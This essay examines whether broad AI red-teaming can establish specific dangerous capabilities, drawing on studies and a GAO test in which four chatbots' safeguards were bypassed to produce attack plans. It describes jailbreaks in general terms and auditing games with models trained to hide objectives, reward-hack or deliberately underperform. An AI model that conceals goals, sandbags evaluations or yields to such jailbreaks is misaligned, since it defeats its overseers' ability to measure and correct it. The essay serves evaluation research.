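# Whether General Red-Teaming Can Establish Which Dangerous Capability an AI Model Has

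## Red-teaming, and what a claim about one capability says

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. To red-team an AI model, testers mostly write prompts, or have another program write them, and look for ones that make the model do something its developer doesn't want it to do, such as explain how to build a weapon. AI companies and governments rely on this testing when they judge whether a model is safe to release. Often, though, they need to know whether the model has one particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network or helping an untrained person make a pathogen.

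General red-teaming is adversarial testing that looks for any harmful behaviour, without fixing a single hazard in advance. A hazard-specific evaluation measures one named dangerous capability against a stated level. It isn't obvious that general red-teaming can establish which dangerous capability a model has. Comparing the two as sources of evidence first requires knowing what it means to claim that a model "has" a capability, and that claim has more parts than it first appears to.

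### Where the term comes from

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, follow earlier historians in tracing red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious institutions. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the players who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, against a blue team that represented the United States. Computer security then adopted the term for exercises in which people model an adversary and map where a system is open to attack. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also stresses that red-teaming began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and only later became a technical procedure. Such an exercise succeeds if it surprises the people who commissioned it, and nobody originally expected it to measure anything.

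The best-known definition of AI red-teaming comes from US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023), which describes it as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system. Its examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. In *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is broader than the usage in security, because the testing need not concern security or involve an adversarial attack. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order and found the definition "strikingly vague". It does not specify which risks red-teaming can catch, who should take part and with what resources, how to report the findings, or whether red-teaming is enough on its own.

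The policy database AGORA lists the order as defunct. JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* that a 2026 order by President Donald Trump calls for a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The process is meant to help officials determine which models count as "covered frontier models". It concerns one named capability, whereas the 2023 definition covered flaws of every kind.

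Practitioners still have no common definition of red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeats the finding that the field lacks consensus on the practice's scope, structure and assessment criteria. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that AI red-teaming has no coherent theoretical foundation, but infers from what red teams do that their main aim is coverage, meaning a view of a model's whole "harm surface". If that is the aim, red-teaming will probably be better at showing people where to look than at showing how much of one ability a model has.

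### Open-ended search, expert red-teaming and tests for one hazard

Red-teaming can also be narrower than the 2023 definition suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates open-ended exercises, which explore for new risks, from domain-specific ones, which experts in a field carry out. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same split in OpenAI's instructions to outside testers. Testers doing exploratory work often get open-ended instructions and the freedom to test as they choose, while for more structured work OpenAI may fix the domains and threat models beforehand. A threat model describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, with what resources and with what help from the model. Ahmad and colleagues summarize it as "risks of what, to whom, posed by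 whom or what?"

Two of their cases show the difference between the two kinds of exercise. Testers of the speech features of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came across instances of the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues give this as an example of discovering a new risk. The scientists who tested OpenAI's o1 models set out to assess how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

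Expert red-teaming of this sort comes close to a hazard-specific evaluation because it fixes the subject. But it need not define what level of ability would count as dangerous or compare the model with what people can already do, and it may end in an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Feffer and colleagues provide a list of planning questions so that organisers decide in advance whether they want to illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them, or assess the risk of one specific vulnerability, such as giving out a recipe for explosives. Organisers who choose a specific vulnerability then have to explain why they picked it and what threshold of risk they would accept.

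Hazard-specific evaluations mostly take one of three forms:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of marking, so that testers can compare one model with another.
- A task-based test gives the model the dangerous job itself, or a safe imitation of it such as a simulated network to break into, and records how far the model gets.
- An uplift trial has some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with the model over what they achieve without it.

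The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts such tests by the question they address: "is the model capable?" for benchmarks and other capability tests, and "is the model useful?" for uplift studies. CSET groups red-teaming with uplift studies because red-teamers often test whether a model's guardrails hold against a person trying to get past them. This suggests that a successful red-team attack and a high score on a capability test are findings about different things.

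### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do when it is properly prompted and equipped and does not refuse. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal or a filter on inputs and outputs.

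Suppose a tester asks a model for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model may refuse. It may refuse at first but comply when the tester wraps the request in a story, which is called a jailbreak. Or it may agree at once and produce a program that doesn't run. The jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed. Agreeing at once and producing a broken program shows something about the model's propensity and, if anything, counts against the capability. Only a working program bears directly on what the model can do, and even then much depends on what counts as working. Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. This figure mixes these outcomes unless the judge separates them.

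The version of the model that testers receive also determines which of these properties they can assess. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model without safety mitigations lets a developer learn about its underlying risks, but that a raw model without later training is harder to use and generally does not show the full extent of its possible capabilities. Testing the released product, with every filter in place, shows accurately how the safeguards perform but reveals less about the model's underlying ability, because a model may refuse a task whether or not it could do it.

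### The objection to "dangerous capabilities"

Some researchers reject the phrase "dangerous capability". Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls the focus on dangerous capabilities a mistake because it confuses an ability with a harmful use of that ability. The standard example is writing malware, software that damages or breaks into computers. Burden considers this more an application of programming skill to a dangerous task than a separate capability, since people who defend computers use the same skill. Having an ability also doesn't show how likely anyone is to use it. Most humans could do a good deal of harm but don't, because of norms and incentives, so Burden would rather have evaluators look for the circumstances that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour. The label also draws attention away from dangers that don't come from a "dangerous capability", such as a medical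 system that treats patients badly or refuses some of them because of their race.

Part of this is right, and cheap to accommodate. "Dangerous" does describe a use, so an evaluator should name the use: the model can take over a network of such and such a kind, in place of the model has "cyber capability". The point about inclination seems weaker where the worry is misuse. When a criminal asks a model for help, the criminal brings the intention, and whatever restraint the model has is one more safeguard to get around. What remains to find out is how much the model could do for him. (Where the worry is that a model might do harm unprompted, its propensity matters as much as Burden thinks.)

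Measuring general skill is also a poor substitute for testing the particular use. A model can write excellent code and still lose track of what it is doing halfway through an intrusion that takes hours, or fail to notice that the password it found an hour ago opens the next machine. To learn whether the general skill carries over, evaluators have to give the model the specific task. This is consistent with Burden's own recommendations, which favour inferring an underlying ability from performance on many tasks of known difficulty over reporting a raw score. The worry about attention is harder to answer, because testing for a short list of hazards does leave other harms for someone else to examine. That is a good argument for keeping broad red-teaming, despite its weaknesses as a measurement.

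Burden also complains, probably more usefully, that evaluations by companies and testing organisations tend to treat a capability as the mere possibility of a behaviour. People want a test to predict what the system will do consistently, so a claim about a capability needs to include how often the model succeeds, among other things.

### The fields of a capability claim

The claim "This model has dangerous capability X" leaves at least six things unspecified: the actor, the task, the level of success, the reliability, the tools and resources, and the comparison with what the actor could do without the model. "This model" also needs to be specified, because a result for one variant may not hold for another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the identity of the system under test among the elements of an evaluation. That identity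 consists of the system's name, its version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant, which is one trained further for a particular purpose.

How much a model helps an attacker may depend on the attacker's skill. The same model may add a lot for a teenager and nothing for a professional hacker, or it may help only the professional, if the teenager can't tell which of its suggestions are good. CSET cites an uplift study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

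Carro and colleagues point out that many evaluations involve several coordinated steps, which either the system or a human may choose. If a human plans the steps and the model carries them out, the human is partly responsible for the success, and the claim has to include the human's role.

**Level of success.** In Burden's maze example, a score of 80 per cent means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the mazes were, whereas "reliably solves mazes up to this size" describes what the solver can do. For a network attack, the equivalent of maze size would be the number of machines, the quality of the defences and how much control the attacker gains. A capability threshold is a level of success at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection.

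One successful transcript is weak evidence that a model can do a task reliably. In Burden's notation, R(π, μ) is the response of a system π on one instance μ of a task, and ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)] is its performance on that instance, averaged over many tries. If success scores 1 and failure 0, ψ is the probability of success. A successful transcript is a single draw of R on a single instance, so it establishes little more than that ψ is above zero there. If the tester tried only once, a true success rate as low as 5 per cent is still barely plausible, because a model with that rate would succeed on a single try one time in twenty. If the tester tried 200 times and kept the one success, the natural estimate is half a per cent. A reliable model also has to succeed across instances, and Burden asks what it would mean for a chess program to beat a world champion and lose to an amateur.

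**Tools and resources.** Carro and colleagues list the interface, the configuration settings, any auxiliary tools, the budget of queries or computation, and the hardware. Feffer and colleagues also ask whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's, which matters a good deal for hazards.

Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that explains something anyone could find with a search engine may break its developer's rules without making anyone more dangerous.

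The table below fills in the fields for one cyber claim, invented for illustration along with its numbers. The right-hand column does the same for "it wrote malicious code", a sentence that often appears in accounts of red-teaming.

| Field | "It can take over a small company's network" | "It wrote malicious code" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person with no security training, who names the target and gives no further guidance | Blank: a tester of unknown skill |
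| Task | Starting from one employee's laptop, take control of a simulated network of 30 computers with ordinary defences | Produce some code that a judge considers malicious |
| Level of success | Administrator rights over the server that manages every account | Blank, unless somebody ran the code |
| Reliability | At least 5 of 10 attempts, on networks new to the model | At least once, in an unknown number of attempts |
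| Tools and resources | A command line, freely available attack tools, 24 hours and $500 of computation | Blank, though often just a chat window |
| Comparison | The same person, with the same tools and a search engine but no model, succeeds in fewer than 1 of 10 attempts | Blank |

The sentence about malicious code does specify a task, but poorly, because "malicious" describes the code's purpose and not how hard it is to write. A three-line script that deletes every file in a folder can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on whose computer it runs on, and any model that can program can write it. So a model that could take over the company's network and a model that would get stuck on the first laptop are about equally likely to produce such a script. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore close to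 one, and the result should hardly change anyone's mind about which of the two models they have.

The gaps in red-team reports come mostly from how people run the exercises, and less from careless reporting. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current practice as "elicitation-centric", meaning that the exercise ends as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether and how a user could put that content to work. It also notes that the reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. A red team could go further by running the code, repeating the attempt on other targets, and comparing a novice who has the model with one who doesn't. But a team that does all this is measuring one chosen hazard against a stated level, so it is running a hazard-specific evaluation even if it calls the work red-teaming.

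### Detection, identification and exclusion

People draw three conclusions from adversarial tests, and each needs different evidence. Detection means concluding that something is wrong with the model, identification that it has a particular capability, and exclusion that it lacks that capability.

Their logical forms differ. Let E be the set of all the ways in which the actor in the claim could prompt and equip the model, within the stated tools and resources. Let s(e) be the model's success rate at the stated task under one such way, e, and let q be the success rate that the claim requires. Leaving the comparison with the unaided actor aside for a moment:

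- Detection requires at least one input, of any kind, that produces at least one harmful output, of any kind.
- Identification requires at least one e in E for which s(e) ≥ q.
- Exclusion requires that s(e) < q for every e in E.

A single genuine example is enough for detection, and the tester doesn't need to have chosen a hazard beforehand. A broad search naturally produces such examples. Burden criticises red-teaming but grants that it is a powerful way of positively identifying particular dangerous behaviours. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms can consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, so testers of a new model should expect to detect something.

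To identify which dangerous capability a model has, the tester has to fix the task and the value of q, find one way of eliciting the model that reaches q, and repeat the attempt often enough to estimate s(e) with some confidence. If the claim includes an advantage over the unaided actor, the tester also needs results from people who worked without the model. One successful method of elicitation is enough, no matter how many others failed.

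An exclusion claim denies exactly what an identification claim asserts, so it must specify the same fields. Nobody can show that a model lacks "the malicious code capability" until someone specifies what having it would amount to. The claim also covers every method e in E, including methods that no tester has thought of, so a finite list of failed attempts cannot establish it by itself. Testers have to argue that their best elicitation came close to what the actor could achieve. They also need some assurance that the test would have detected the capability if the model had it. They usually get this from a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If the positive control also fails the test, a null result (a test that doesn't find the capability) is no evidence that the new model is safe.

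## How a broad red team searches, and what it can find

A broad red team can report only what its members thought to try, on the version of the model they had, in the time they had. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs such a search with outside testers, as it has for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI wants these testers to find risks that nobody had noticed and ways around its safeguards, and to contribute specialist knowledge and an outsider's judgement.

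### The steps of a campaign

OpenAI's staff first choose areas to test, based on early evaluation results and the abilities they expect to have improved. Outside testers then widen the list or make it more specific. For GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the company gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it gave more priority to misinformation and biased images. The company recruits testers to suit these choices. So even an open-ended exercise begins with a guess about where the risks are, and a team with no one who knows virology is unlikely to notice that an answer about viruses is unusually good.

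The organisers also decide which version of the model the testers use, from an early one without safety measures to the product customers already have. Only the released product is sure to include the company's monitoring of its users, but testing then is too late to keep a problem from reaching the public. The interface also affects how they test. An API, a connection meant for programs, lets testers send prompts by script. A chat window like the one customers use encourages them to explore, while a form for labelling data steers them into specific tasks.

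Testers receive written instructions, which may describe the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, the areas of most concern and how to record results. They then try a request, read the reply and change the request. While testing OpenAI's image generators, red-teamers found that "visual synonyms", prompts describing things that look like what the filters forbid, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

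For each finding, a tester typically records the prompt, the output, a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for that level. The company's staff then check whether the output violates an existing policy. If no policy covers the example, they either write one or change what they want the model to do. This is a sensible way to maintain a company's rules, but it sorts findings by the rule they break. Findings labeled "cybersecurity, high risk" might include both a working attack on a well-defended server and a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords) that any fluent writer could have produced, so anyone who wants to know about a capability has to re-sort the examples.

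Ahmad and colleagues list several limits of red teaming. Results go out of date as the company updates the model, the work is expensive, reading harmful material can hurt the testers, and a description of a successful attack can help real attackers. The most serious limit for identifying capabilities is probably that testers need to know more and more. As models take on harder subjects, fewer people can tell a correct laboratory procedure from a fluent but wrong one. A tester without the training may well mark both as harmful, although only the correct one is evidence that the model can help.

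### What changes the findings

Bengio and colleagues say that what red-teaming finds depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of testing they do, and which tools they can use. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

The evidence on team make-up comes from Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey, which compared past exercises. It found that subject experts, academics and company staff examined different risks than crowdsourced testers did, and in more detail. Crowdsourced testers had a time limit and could reach the model only through an API, whereas experts sometimes got a version without guardrails. The experts' knowledge presumably explains some of the difference, but the survey can't show how much, because they often had better access and more time as well.

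Public events take crowdsourcing furthest. In 2023, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted a challenge in which members of the public attacked language models, and Humane Intelligence published a transparency report on it. A crowd helps find new kinds of failure because it brings many different starting ideas, including ones that would never occur to a company's own staff. But it can't easily follow one idea for long. In the previous section's network claim, for example, the model has 24 hours to take over 30 computers, and nobody can test that in a short session.

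The evidence on the number of rounds is even weaker. Feffer and colleagues' survey reports that some organisations ran a single round while others used early results to decide where to look next. This describes what the organisations did but doesn't compare what they found. Later rounds may plausibly find more, since a second team can start from the first team's successes, but they could also narrow the search by leading everyone to look where someone has already found something.

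Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions experimentally in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a request to "make the AI behave badly" to a named risk area with its own list of subcategories, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then took five sets of instructions that companies, universities and a government institute had written for human testers, and had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle version named loss of life, and the narrowest also named step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

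That made 45 versions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, and the researchers sent them to five target models. The prompts failed as first written, so the researchers put them through an automatic procedure that repeatedly revises an attack based on the target's replies. Another model scored each of the 20,812 usable responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

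Overall, 18.3 per cent of attacks succeeded under the broadest instructions, 16.1 per cent under the middle ones and 17.3 per cent under the narrowest. The differences were much larger for some combinations of model and harm. With GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attackers succeeded about one time in seven when their instructions named only physical harm, but about one time in twenty when the instructions named loss of life or ricin. The researchers attribute this to the model refusing specific, severe requests more often than vague ones. If they are right, someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that the model knew little about poisons, when only its refusal rate had changed.

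Instructions that included worked examples of attacks had a higher success rate than those without, at 21.7 against 14.4 per cent. This evidence is weaker, because whether the instructions had examples depended on which of the five original sets the researchers had started from, and those sets differed in many other ways. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the kind of harm named in the instructions. Changing it moved the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-team exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

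The attackers in this experiment were AI models, and human testers might respond to instructions differently, as the researchers note. The success rate also doesn't count how many different problems the attacks reveal, so a team with vague instructions and a low success rate could still find more surprising problems than a team with a higher one.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Suppose a red team has collected 400 findings and sorted them into categories. The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate probability that the next finding will belong to a new category. It is the number of categories that contain exactly one finding, divided by the total number of findings. If there are 6 such categories, the probability is about 6/400, or 1.5 per cent.

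To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 400 findings at random. Its category will be missing from the other 399 only if it was the sole finding in that category, which has probability 6/400. If all the findings came independently from the same process, the removed finding is equivalent to a new one that arrives after 399 others, so a new finding has about the same chance of being the first in its category.

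The algebra is short. Let pᵢ be the probability that a finding falls in category i, and let n be the number of findings. The expected number of categories seen exactly once is

E[N₁] = Σᵢ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n leaves Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the probability that a new finding falls in category i, multiplied by the probability that the n − 1 earlier findings all fell outside it. The sum is therefore the probability that a finding belongs to a category not seen in the n − 1 before it. For large n, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters.

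In the example, the team could expect one or two new categories from its next hundred findings, which helps it decide whether to keep going. An estimate based on a count as small as six is rough, and the true probability could easily be half or twice the estimate.

The estimate also depends on decisions unrelated to the model. If the team merges all its cyber findings into one category, some categories with only one finding disappear and the estimate falls, even though nobody has searched further. Red-teamers' findings aren't independent of each other, either. A tester who discovers a trick may submit 200 variations on it, all in a category that already had many findings. If the team has 400 findings in total, counting those variations as one leaves 201, and the estimate roughly doubles.

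More fundamentally, the 1.5 per cent applies only to the next finding from the same testers, with the same instructions, access and tools. If they all typed questions into a chat window, the estimate does not apply to a test in which the model has a command line and a day to work.

The estimate also does not account for severity, because every finding counts equally. A new way of getting an insulting poem counts as much as the first working plan for an attack on a power station. Rare categories barely affect the estimate, and a severe category may be rare because few testers know enough to reach it. A team can therefore have good Good–Turing coverage and still miss the one ability that a government would want to know about.

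### Letting a model explore another model's abilities

Red-teamers mostly look for bad behaviour. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system that searches broadly for abilities instead. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which may be a copy of the same model. The system repeats a loop:

1. The scientist looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions for the subject and a method of scoring.
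2. It checks its own proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject is doing.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it seems new in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. The model solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. Around 20 per cent of proposals still counted as new at the end. This suggests that the search was far from finished, though it isn't a Good–Turing estimate, because the scientist was trying to be original and also judged what was original.

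When GPT-4o played the scientist several times, it produced much the same collection of tasks each time. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as scientist and invented tasks for GPT-4o, the same number of rounds gave 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. These covered most of what GPT-4o had explored and added odder subjects, such as invented languages and biology inspired by quantum physics. GPT-4o's runs had agreed because the scientist was the same each time, so their agreement didn't show that the search was complete. The sensible remedy, which Lu and colleagues also recommend, is to use several different scientists.

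In principle, such a system is a better way than red-teaming to look for a dangerous capability that nobody had thought of, because it records what the subject can do, not only whether it breaks a rule. But the experiments used only text tasks with a single exchange, which leaves out most of what an attacker on a network does. The automatic scoring is also a problem. Human reviewers judged 92 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks to be clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly agreed with theirs, but agreement dropped on tasks the reviewers rated very difficult. Most of the dangerous abilities that governments worry about involve tasks of that kind. Newer models would presumably be better at both inventing and marking tasks.

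### Hiding something on purpose

Even a long list of findings doesn't show what the search missed. One way to learn what a search can miss is an auditing game, in which researchers plant a property in a model and see whether investigators can find it without any hints about what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators detected it. This is encouraging for open-ended search, because the investigators had to work out for themselves what was wrong. But four teams and one hidden goal are too few to give a reliable success rate.

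Investigators did much worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could have. The others did not hold back, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. A second team of three or four people then spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly.

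These investigators knew what kind of property they were looking for, so their task was narrower than a broad red team's. They still accused all three innocent models in the first phase, largely because the planted habits made ordinary results look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues rightly avoid deriving a general detection rate from a single team and so few models. But a broad red team constantly faces the same difficulty, because every large model has quirks and a tester who finds one has to work out whether it is related to the danger in question.

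Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI model, which let them repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess to it. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) while questioning a model. It then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

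| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it named the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it in many different ways | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

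This is the best evidence that tools change what investigators find, but adding tools did not always help. The last three techniques raised the success rate only when a second model produced a large variety of inputs for them. When the investigator had to write those inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

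The choice of tool also affected which behaviours the investigator found. With the Petri summaries, it recognised a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it only chatted. But it recognised an unusual concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60 when it only chatted, apparently because it spent its effort following up the summaries. The success rate, averaged over the tools, also varied between groups of models, from 51.3 per cent on the easiest to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved the rate by more than about two percentage points.

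The investigator's failures illustrate the difference between detecting a problem and identifying it. One planted behaviour was a growing cheerfulness over the course of a conversation. The Petri summaries explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator attributed it to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It had noticed the problem but misidentified it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy compared with coming up with the right one. Their scoring was also generous, because an auditor who submits ten diagnoses, nine of them wrong, leaves most of the work of identifying the behaviour to someone else. A more capable investigator might close part of the gap between detection and identification.

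All three games planted objectives or behaviours, not dangerous capabilities such as making a pathogen or breaking into a network. It isn't clear whether such capabilities would be easier or harder to find. Most models aren't trained to conceal what they can do, which should make their capabilities easier to find than the secrets in these games. But an ability to attack networks may appear only once somebody has set up a network, supplied the tools and asked for the right thing, whereas flattery shows up in any conversation. The games therefore give a reason for caution about open-ended search in general, but they don't provide a figure that applies to dangerous capabilities.

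### What an open search can do that a fixed test can't

Whoever designs a fixed test decides in advance which results are possible. A benchmark of hacking problems can show that a model solves 10 per cent of them or 90 per cent, but no score on it would have revealed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. Someone had to notice that while talking to the model. In an open search, a tester who sees a hint of an unexpected ability can also investigate it with the next prompt, whereas a benchmark continues to its next item.

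Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers noticed GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. This didn't establish how well GPT-4 could hide a message, but it led OpenAI to build further evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3, where open-ended testing had exposed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. Its staff had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers' and used them to build an automatic test of whether the system refused such requests or rewrote them safely. A developer can rerun a test like this on every new version with little effort. But the prompts are all based on what one group of people found, so the test shares that group's blind spots, and people need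 to repeat the open-ended testing when a model gains a new kind of input or new tools.

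## What a successful attack proves

Suppose a tester tells a chatbot that she is studying for a security exam, and it writes her a program meant to take control of a company's web server. A judge marks the attack as a success. She has found a problem, because the developer trained the model to refuse such requests. But she has to rule out several more ordinary explanations for the result before she can say that the model can break into servers.

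### From a harmful output to a capability

The program may be wrong, and judges can miss this, especially when the judge is another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) cites earlier research in which commonly used judges counted made-up answers as successful attacks.

The tester needs to run the program the model wrote, because even a correct program may fail if the server runs different software from what the model assumed. How much of the work the model did also matters. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI grades this by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target.

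Attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so Scale grades the whole conversation. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, its graders count the model as having provided the tool. This is a good rule for testing safeguards, but it can overstate the model's capability, because the person who knew how to divide the job and fit the pieces together may have done the hardest part.

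Next, the tester should try to reproduce the result in a new conversation and on a fresh copy of the server. If only one program in 200 works, the model is unreliable but may still be dangerous, since an attacker can run all 200 and keep the one that works. A laboratory procedure with the same success rate would be far less useful to a novice, who might need weeks to try each version and might not know why one failed.

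The program might also be available without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is how well people do with the model and H is how well they do without it. Even if the transcript looks alarming, U is close to 1 for this task if the tester could have downloaded an equivalent program in ten minutes.

Even a program that passes all these checks could have come from a model that remembered a published attack or from one that worked out the server's weakness for itself. Only the ability to work out weaknesses would help an attacker against a server whose weaknesses nobody has written about.

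### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a red-team exercise that included more of these checks than most. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, covers tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from that spring. The investigators didn't tell the companies about the tests.

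GAO investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). At some point, all four platforms refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, which GAO withheld, and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

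GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who presented the findings for GAO, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an impact, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The checks also found mistakes, including a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it didn't test every instruction or claim that a real attack would succeed.

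This is much better evidence than a judge's label, but the experts assessed plans that the investigators had assembled partly from outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from everyone else's. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT did ultimately provide information someone could use in an attack. Both can be right, since an expert's approval of the assembled plan shows what the investigators and the chatbot could produce together. A novice with the same chatbot might have produced a worse one.

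According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO acknowledged that the details "were not novel" and that many of them are on the internet. It thought the danger was mainly speed, because plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours. It added that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that GAO had not measured uplift because it had no baseline for work done without a model. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

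The figure of weeks or months is therefore GAO's estimate, and the size of the advantage depends on it. Suppose the task takes 12 hours with a chatbot, and performance in the uplift ratio means speed. U is 2 if a person with a search engine would need 24 hours, and 20 if that person would need six 40-hour weeks. Nobody timed such a person, so the test can't establish whether the chatbot is a modest convenience or a large advantage.

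The companies' other replies mostly concerned safeguards:

- Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings.
- Google said the tests involved earlier models.
- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates paid US accounts like GAO's differently, because they carry less risk than free or foreign ones.
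- OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report didn't independently verify this.

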